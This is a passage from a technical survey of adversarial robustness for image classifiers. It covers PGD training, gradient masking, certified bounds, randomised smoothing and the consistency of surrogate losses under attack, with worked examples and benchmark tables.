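4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $K$ steps are done, then update the network's weights using the loss at $z_K$.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_{U(x)}\big(z_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z \ell(f(z_k), y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{U(x)}$ is the projection. Take the earlier linear example, with weights $(2, -1)$, input $(1, 0.5)$, label $+1$ and a budget of 0.3. Starting from the input itself with $\alpha = 0.2$, the search moves to $(0.8, 0.7)$ and then to $(0.6, 0.9)$, which projection brings back to $(0.7, 0.8)$. That is the exact worst point. On a deep network the search may stop at a point that is only the worst in its neighbourhood.

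Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why train at the point found?

The worst point depends on the weights, so it moves when the weights change. The update in step 4 ignores this and treats $z_K$ as fixed. A result from optimisation called Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. Let $L(\theta, z)$ be the loss with weights $\theta$ at input $z$, and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{z \in U(x)} L(\theta, z)$. If $U(x)$ is closed and bounded, $L$ is continuous and has a continuous gradient in $\theta$, and only one point $z^*$ reaches the maximum, then

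$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z^*).$$

A small change in the weights moves the worst point, but to first order this movement does not change the loss, because $z^*$ was already the attacker's best choice.

When inputs tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not show how to lower the worst-case loss $\phi$. Suppose the attacker can choose between two inputs, with losses $1 + \theta$ and $1 - \theta$. At $\theta = 0$ both losses are 1, and $\phi$ is as low as it can be. A trainer who looks only at the first input sees a gradient of 1 and lowers $\theta$, which raises the second loss above 1. Mądry and colleagues state that any nonzero gradient at a worst point gives a direction that lowers $\phi$, but no such direction exists here. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem that allows ties. If the loss is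 convex in the weights, the gradient at any of the tied points is a subgradient of $\phi$, meaning the slope of a line (or plane) that touches $\phi$ and never rises above it. A subgradient is enough for some optimisation methods, though a single step may still raise $\phi$.

Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions because their loss isn't convex in the weights and ReLU units make it non-differentiable at some points. More importantly, the search usually doesn't find the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but notes that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker argument. If the search stops at a local maximum, the theorem holds for a smaller set around it, so the update still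 lowers the loss at the attack that the search found. The update may not lower the loss at a worse attack elsewhere in $U(x)$. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search ends far below the maximum, and notes that people generally stop the search early.

### Models that learn to beat the search

The training loss is the loss that a search finds, so it falls whether the network becomes more robust or becomes harder to search.

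This function shows how a search can fail:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [-0.5, 0.5].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the margin, which the attacker wants to make small. It is 1 for $x \geq 0$ and $x + 1$ for negative $x$, falling to 0.5 at the left end. A gradient search that starts at 0.2 finds a slope of zero, never moves, and returns a margin of 1. This is gradient masking, where inputs with a higher loss exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Random restarts help here because half the starting points are on the slope, so five random starts have only a 3% chance of missing it. For an image with thousands of pixels, useful starting points may be far rarer.

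A network can also exploit the way an attack is built. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that adversarially trained models sometimes did better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack used the true label to compute its change to the image, and the models learned to recognise the regularities this left.

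The search that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. On a linear model, this step reaches the worst point. On a deep network, training can make the loss low where the step lands but high elsewhere in the ball. Robustness to stronger attacks then falls to nearly zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives a small network's accuracy under strong attack after multi-step PGD training and after N-FGSM, a single-step method that first adds random noise to the image. The budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

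| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| Multi-step PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

At budgets up to 16/255, the single-step method is about one point behind multi-step training. At 32/255 it leaves no robustness. That budget is so large that multi-step training barely works either, but the failure is worrying because results at smaller budgets show no sign of it. N-AAER, a single-step method with added regularisation, kept 3.46% robust accuracy at 32/255.

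A weak search isn't always harmful. Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 4/255. Training had a long first stage on small images and a short second stage on full-sized ones. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 52.5% whether the first stage used one search step or three. Using one step instead of three in the second stage lowered it to 50.6%, but raised accuracy on clean images from 73.0% to 75.0%. So it seems possible to save most of the computation early on, provided that the search is stronger at the end and the budget is moderate.

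To find out whether a model is robust or its adversarial examples are just hard to find, testers need attacks that the training didn't use. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which has fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. If Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench also restricts which models it admits, to exclude defences that only stop gradient-based attacks. Even so, a model's accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower that bound.

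### Interval bounds

An upper bound on the loss doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding attacks. The simplest way to get one is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit could take. In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

- $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so $x + 1$ is between 0.5 and 1.5.
- $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is therefore between 0.5 and 1.5, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is between 0 and 0.5.
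- The difference is at least $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and at most $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$.

A search that tries only $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$ finds a margin of 1 at both. The three answers, with the logistic loss for each margin, are:

| Method | Smallest margin | Largest logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search at 0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Exact answer | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bound | 0 | 0.69 |

Only the interval bound can safely support a guarantee. The search missed the worst input, so a claim that the loss stays below 0.31 would be false. But the interval bound is loose. The true margin never falls below 0.5, yet the bound can't certify that the prediction is correct, which requires a margin above 0. The bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent. It reaches 0 by combining the first unit's value at $x = -0.5$ with the second unit's value at $x = 0.5$, and no single input produces both.

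Splitting the interval fixes this. On $[-0.5, 0]$ the second unit is always 0 and the first is at least 0.5, so the difference is at least 0.5. On $[0, 0.5]$ the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5, so the difference is again at least 0.5. One split is therefore enough to find the exact minimum, 0.5. Complete verifiers similarly split the problem wherever a unit could be on or off and compute bounds for each part. They always reach the right answer eventually, but the number of parts can double with each split.

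For a full network, the calculation goes layer by layer. Suppose each input to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ is within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$. The outputs before the ReLU are then within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges for the next layer. At the last layer, the trainer takes the lowest score in the correct class's range and the highest score in each other class's range, and computes the loss from those. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the slack grows with depth.

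### Training on the upper bound

Certified training lowers the interval bound directly, but networks trained only on attacks rarely have useful bounds. Melis and colleagues trained a 7-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 2/255, and it classified 72.41% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Their verifier failed to certify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds. The network may well be robust on most images, but for now its proven robust accuracy is about 0%.

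One might expect better bounds to make better training objectives. A linear relaxation, for example, replaces the troublesome ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On $[-0.5, 0.5]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \leq 0.5x + 0.25$, so

$$f(x) \;\geq\; (x + 1) - (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75 \;\geq\; 0.5,$$

which is the exact minimum. Yet Melis and colleagues report that training on linear relaxations consistently gives worse networks than training on intervals. They mention two findings that may explain this. According to Jovanović and colleagues, tighter relaxations make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues found that interval training changes the network so that intervals become tighter on it, whereas training on other relaxations doesn't.

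Interval training has its own cost, since it pushes the network towards functions that are too simple. Most recent methods therefore mix attacks with bounds:

- SABR searches for an attack, then computes interval bounds on a small box around it instead of on all of $U(x)$.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises the weighted average $(1-\alpha)\underline{L} + \alpha\overline{L}$, where $\underline{L}$ comes from PGD and $\overline{L}$ from intervals.
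- AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' own method, replaces the PGD loss with one that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the answers that an adversarially trained network gives on clean ones.

These losses can all fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the finished network. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the prediction. Melis and colleagues compare the methods on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

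| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or a variant | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Mixing helps a lot at the smaller budget. At 8/255, it improves clean accuracy but adds almost nothing to certified accuracy, and most differences between methods at that budget are too small to be meaningful.

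As Melis and colleagues lowered the weight on the interval term in AD-CERT, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply because the network had become too hard to verify.

At 2/255, the AD-CERT network classifies 68.39% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certifies 65.08%, so its true robust accuracy on those images is between the two. For the network trained only with PGD, the bounds are roughly 0% and 72.41%. A defender who needs a guarantee should prefer the AD-CERT network, although the PGD network may be more robust.

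### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network can also have a bound built into its design. If moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the score $f(x)$ by more than $Kd$, then $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and a two-class prediction can't change within distance $|f(x)|/K$ of $x$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double distances, the product is 1,024, and a score of 0.5 certifies a radius of only about 0.0005.

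Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and operations that shift parts of the image horizontally or vertically. Certified accuracy on ImageNet kept rising as the design was scaled to 2 billion parameters. The certificate is deterministic and takes hardly any computation once the network has run, but it covers only $\ell_2$ changes.

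### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. Let $f$ be the original classifier, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the class that $f$ predicts most often under this noise. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the $\ell_2$ radius

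$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how quickly the votes can shift. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by the same distance. Among all regions that contain 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For that region, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ falls by exactly $r/\sigma$. Similarly, $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ rises by at most $r/\sigma$, so the two can't be equal until $r$ reaches $R$.

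The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$. An attacker may still fool the base classifier $f$ with a tiny change, so a defender who certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ gets no protection from the certificate. *CEAR* (2026), which applies smoothing to groups of networks, therefore defines certified accuracy by the smoothed classifier's correct predictions.

It is also a statistical guarantee. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the defender samples noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 100,000 samples agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 1.9. No classifier, however good, can get a larger certified radius with these settings. With 1,000 samples the maximum is about 1.2.

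More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to classify. Comparing published numbers takes care. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 8.52% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with $\sigma = 0.25$ for its method, HyCAS. With 100,000 samples, the formula above can't certify a radius larger than about 0.95 at that noise level, so these certificates must rely on something else as well.

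Finally, the guarantee covers an $\ell_2$ ball. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.64 protects against $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 3/255.

### Current figures for images

The table shows leading results from 2026 sources. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training. SortNet, like LipNeXt, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, but its certificate here is for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

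| Dataset and set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | – | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | – | Bunzel |
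| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | – | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | – | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The AutoAttack figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, and its top ImageNet entry isn't the best published result. Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% at the same budget in January 2024, using a model with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images.

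Some methods that use randomness or learned structure have higher reported certified accuracy. HyCAS has a reported accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with a reported 51% for CEAR. A lead that large needs independent checking. The paper also reports that methods using diffusion models, which can remove noise from an image before classification, still do better on ImageNet, but that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

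On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 35 points above the best certified accuracy. The two figures come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much attacks overstate the first model's robustness. The certified model gets only 55% of clean images right, which would rule it out for most uses. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but by less. Bunzel finds that the top robust model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on clean images for CIFAR-10, and 12.2 points below for ImageNet. Some of that gap reflects weaker architectures. Between robust and ordinary models of the same architecture, Bunzel finds an average gap of 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset and budget.

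The ImageNet rows are even harder to compare, because the sets differ so much in size. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 6.1. A certificate at $\ell_2$ radius 1 therefore covers only a small part of what the AutoAttack test permits.

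## When an easier loss can stand in for classification error

Adversarial training and certified training both minimise a smooth surrogate loss, usually the logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. The defender wants few errors, which a low enough worst-case loss guarantees. But when the classes overlap, or the attacker can push them together, even the best predictor's loss may be too high for this guarantee to be useful. The defender then has to rely on the predictor with the lowest surrogate risk also making the fewest worst-case errors.

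### Consistency without an attacker

Let $f(x)$ be a score, and let the classifier answer +1 if $f(x) > 0$ and −1 otherwise. The surrogate loss is $\phi(yf(x))$, where $\phi$ falls as the margin grows. If an input has label +1 with probability $\eta$, a score of $a$ has expected loss

$$C_\phi(\eta, a) = \eta\,\phi(a) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-a).$$

For the logistic loss and $\eta = 0.7$, the best score is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. This is positive, so the classifier predicts the more common label. The score at one input doesn't affect the loss at another, so an unrestricted learner can choose the best score for each input separately.

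A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, whenever a sequence of predictors brings the surrogate risk to its minimum, it also brings the error rate to its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and slopes downward there. The logistic and hinge losses meet this condition.

If $\eta$ is exactly 0.5, the score that minimizes expected logistic loss is 0. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost as good, but they give opposite predictions. Without an attacker this doesn't matter, because either prediction is wrong half the time.

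### The condition under attack

It does matter once an attacker can move inputs around. If scores near zero are positive in some places and negative in others, the attacker can choose whichever sign is wrong. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement as before, with both risks replaced by their worst-case versions. In other words, whenever

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \phi(yf_n(z))\Big]$$

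approaches its minimum along a sequence $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the adversarial risk of $f_n$ must approach its minimum too.

Frank and Niles-Weed, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found exactly which losses pass. They assume two classes, inputs that are lists of $d$ numbers, and an attacker who can move each input anywhere in a norm ball of fixed radius. The loss must be continuous, never increase, and tend to 0 as the margin grows. The learner may use essentially any function (technically, any Borel measurable one). Under these assumptions, $\phi$ is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

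$$\inf_a \frac{\phi(a) + \phi(-a)}{2} < \phi(0).$$

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The condition therefore requires some nonzero score to have a lower expected loss on that input than a score of zero.

| Loss | $\phi(a)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-a})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
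| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-a)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{a})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1, \max(0, 1-a/\rho))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{a-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |

No convex loss can stand in for classification error under attack. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, using the fact that the average of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(-a)$ is at least $\phi(0)$ when $\phi$ is convex. They also showed that the plain sigmoid fails, although it isn't convex, and conjectured that shifting it would help. The theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture.

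### A sequence that fools the logistic loss

In the counterexample, which Frank and Niles-Weed adapted from Meunier and colleagues, both classes are equally common and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius $R$. The attacker can move any input by up to $2R$, which is enough to reach any other point in the ball. Because the classes have the same distribution, no classifier can have an error below 1/2, and a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this.

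Let $f_n$ be $1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker moves inputs labelled −1 to the centre and inputs labelled +1 anywhere else, so the adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$. But the worst-case margin is always $-1/n$, so the worst-case surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$, which tends to $\phi(0)$. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the minimum worst-case surrogate risk.

With $n = 100$, the worst-case logistic risk is 0.698, about 0.005 above its minimum of 0.693, yet the attacker succeeds every time. Tests on unaltered data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because every classifier has an ordinary error of 1/2 here.

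The $\rho$-margin loss rules this sequence out. It equals 1 for every score on the wrong side, however small, so $f_n$ has a worst-case risk of 1 for every $n$. A constant score of $\rho$ has a risk of 1/2, so the risk of $f_n$ stays at least 1/2 above the minimum.

Frank and Niles-Weed's general proof works the same way, starting from the worst pair of distributions in the minimax theorem. A sequence that minimises the worst-case surrogate risk must also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on that pair. If the condition holds, there is some $c > 0$ such that any score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever the label probabilities. Such scores must therefore become rare on the attacked data. Once they are rare, an attacker who finds an error that does not occur under the worst pair must also raise the loss by at least $\phi(0) - \phi(c)$.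 Such increases must become rare as the sequence's worst-case surrogate risk approaches its minimum, so its adversarial classification risk must approach the minimum too.

Consistency makes optimisation harder. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for scores below zero, so a misclassified example contributes no gradient. For linear models, the worst-case loss is also no longer convex.

Whether a loss is consistent can depend on how a score of 0 is treated. Some earlier papers counted 0 as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues point out that no convex loss is then consistent, even without an attacker. At a single input with equally likely labels, a score of 0 minimises the convex loss but has an error of 1, while the optimum is 1/2. A negative result under that rule may therefore have nothing to do with attacks. The counterexample above avoids this problem because its classifier assigns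 one label to every score, including 0.

### How much this matters for real data

The logistic loss also fails when the attacker can't move every input anywhere. In the earlier example on $[-1, 1]$, the label is the sign of $x$ and the attacker can move $x$ by 0.1. One classifier in that example gives the wrong answer between −0.1 and 0.1, so it has twice the lowest possible adversarial risk. Let its score be 100 above 0.1, −100 below −0.1, and in between −0.01 for positive inputs and 0.01 for the rest.

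An attack can lower the score of any positive input below 0.2 to −0.01 but no further, so the worst-case logistic loss there is 0.698. Negative inputs above −0.2 have the same worst-case loss. Together these inputs make up 20% of the data, and the other 80% have almost no loss, so the worst-case logistic risk is about 0.1396. Every predictor has a risk of at least 0.1386, because the worst attack leaves 20% of the data evenly mixed between the classes, where the logistic loss averages at least 0.693. This predictor is therefore only about 0.001 above the best surrogate risk. Shrinking the scores in the middle closes that gap and leaves the adversarial risk at 0.2.

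Suppose the data have a density, so no single point has positive probability. Frank shows in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that a convex loss such as the logistic is then adversarially consistent for that distribution if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is "unique up to degeneracy".

To define this, describe each classifier by the region where it answers +1. Two best classifiers with regions $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region $A$ with

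$$A_1 \cap A_2 \subseteq A \subseteq A_1 \cup A_2$$

also gives a best classifier. Put another way, one can mix their answers in any pattern where they disagree without raising the adversarial risk. The best classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all the best classifiers are equivalent in this sense. On the interval, the thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1 are both best, but the predictor with wrong signs in the middle is a mixture of the two and has twice their error. In the ball, mixing "always +1" with "always −1" raises the error from 1/2 to 1.

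Frank gives two examples with normally distributed classes on a line:

- If the classes have the same mean but different variances, the best robust classifier is unique at every attack radius, so convex losses are always consistent.
- If they have the same variance but different means, it is unique only when the radius is less than half the distance between the means. For means of −1 and 1, convex losses are consistent up to a radius of 1 and fail from there on.

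So a convex loss often works, but it can fail at a larger attack radius, and a small radius doesn't guarantee that it works. On the interval, several thresholds tie for the lowest adversarial risk at any radius up to 0.5. Frank also cites a distribution where the best ordinary classifier is unique but the best robust classifier isn't unique at any positive radius. It is still an open problem which realistic distributions, such as those of photographs, have a unique best robust classifier.

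Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, show that the best robust classifiers are close to the best ordinary one when $\varepsilon$ is small. They assume that the class densities are continuous and cross cleanly at the ordinary decision boundary. Within any bounded region, the best robust classifiers then lie within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the best ordinary one if its boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. Two best robust classifiers can therefore disagree only in a narrow band when $\varepsilon$ is small. But the result is about minimisers of the 0-1 risk, so it doesn't show that training on a convex loss will find one.

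### From surrogate risk to error rate

Consistency only describes the limit, and training always stops before reaching it. A surrogate risk bound applies even to a predictor that hasn't reached the minimum. A predictor's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds the minimum. For the $\rho$-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess adversarial risk is never larger than the excess surrogate risk. This holds because the lowest worst-case $\rho$-margin risk equals the lowest adversarial risk, and the $\rho$-margin loss is never below the 0-1 error.

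*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* extends this to other losses. Take a worst attack on the surrogate and look at the attacked data. Suppose that almost every attacked input has a more common label with probability at least $1/2 + \alpha$. Then

$$\text{excess adversarial risk} \;\leq\; \frac{2.62}{\phi(0) - C^*_\phi(1/2 - \alpha)} \times \text{excess surrogate risk},$$

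where $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss at an input whose label is +1 with probability $\eta$, and the denominator must be positive. The 2.62 is a rounded $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$. For some common losses the multiplier comes to:

| Loss | $\alpha$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin | 0 | 5.2 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 20 |
| Logistic | 0.05 | 520 |
| Logistic | 0 | No bound |

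The known multiplier for the $\rho$-margin loss is 1, so the general bound is loose by a factor of about five for this loss. Frank says the constant may not be the best possible.

For the logistic loss, the bound on excess error depends strongly on $\alpha$. An excess surrogate risk of 0.001 allows at most 2 percentage points of excess error when $\alpha = 0.25$, but up to 52 when $\alpha = 0.05$. A defender can't estimate $\alpha$ from the label noise in the original dataset, because $\alpha$ describes the attacked data. In the interval example, every clean label is certain, but the attack makes 20% of the data perfectly ambiguous, so $\alpha$ is 0.

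Frank proves a weaker bound for cases where the attacked data come arbitrarily close to an even mixture but the best robust classifier is still unique. This bound depends on how much of the attacked data is nearly ambiguous. For two normal classes with equal variances, it gets worse as the attack radius approaches half the distance between the means.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if some predictor makes no errors under attack, for example because the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, then any surrogate loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one. In this case, the worst-case error is at most $1/\phi(0)$ times the worst-case surrogate loss, a factor of only 1.44 for the logistic loss. Convex losses are therefore safest when the classes are well separated and most doubtful when the attacker can make them overlap.

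### When the learner can't use every function

All of these results assume that the learner can choose any function, but real learners choose from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. They need $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, which requires that driving the surrogate risk to its lowest value within $\mathcal{H}$ also drives the error to its lowest value within $\mathcal{H}$. Even without an attacker, a loss can have one kind of consistency without the other. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that were consistent only within the class did much better than one that was consistent over all functions.

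The problem in the ball example persists even in a simple class that excludes its strange function, which is positive at a single point. For example, the class of linear scores with an offset contains $f_n(x) = x_1/n$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate. An attack of radius $2R$ can move any input to either side of the plane $x_1 = 0$, so the adversarial risk is 1. No reachable score is larger than $3R/n$ in size, so the worst-case logistic risk still tends to its minimum of 0.693 as $n$ grows. The class also contains constant scores, which have an error of only 1/2.

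Zhong's thesis, which draws on work with Awasthi, Mao and Mohri, shows that the problem is general. It replaces the asymptotic definition with $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, which limit how far a predictor's error can exceed the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$, given how far its surrogate risk exceeds the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$. No non-trivial bound exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses or of the sigmoid, under assumptions that most hypothesis classes in use satisfy. The $\rho$-margin loss does have such bounds, including for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer.

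These bounds apply to a predictor at any stage of training. Zhong also finds that, without an attacker, smooth losses of the margin share a square-root rate near zero, so part of the logistic loss's weakness is unrelated to attacks. At this rate, an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 can mean an excess error on the order of 0.01.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the point in $U(x)$ with the highest logistic loss is also the point with the lowest margin. If any point in the set is misclassified, an attacker who maximises the loss exactly will end at a misclassified one. This breaks down with three or more classes. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the true class, and it ignores how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the attacker can choose between two points:

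| | True class | Other two classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| Point B | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which does no harm, and misses the error at B. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mismatch grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a model can classify an input correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 0.0011, which makes the cross-entropy 6.8. If the model gives the true class 0.49 and another class 0.51, its answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

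A surrogate loss can still guarantee robustness in some cases, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that using one in this way "voids all guarantees" of robustness. If the exact worst-case cross-entropy is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability at every permitted point, so no permitted attack causes an error. If the cross-entropy at some point is above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, that point is certainly misclassified. Between these two values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is right. For ten classes this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, which is wide enough to be a real problem.

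Robey and colleagues fix this by giving the attacker and the defender different objectives. Their attack, BETA, runs one search for each wrong class $j$, so nine for CIFAR-10. Each search looks for the point that maximises $f_j(z) - f_y(z)$, the score of class $j$ minus the score of the true class. The attacker keeps the point with the largest difference, which in the example is B. If that difference is positive, the point is misclassified. If an exact search finds no positive difference, $U(x)$ contains no error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but at the point the attacker keeps.

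They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under APGD, a stronger form of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. It includes results for both the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and the final one.

| Training | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
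| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With the same number of steps, the best checkpoints from BETA and PGD are equally robust, so correcting the mismatch gains little if training stops at the right time. But BETA's robustness doesn't decline later in training, while PGD's does. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the wrong surrogate, but their experiment also gives BETA nine searches per image and PGD only one, so it can't show that the objective alone made the difference.

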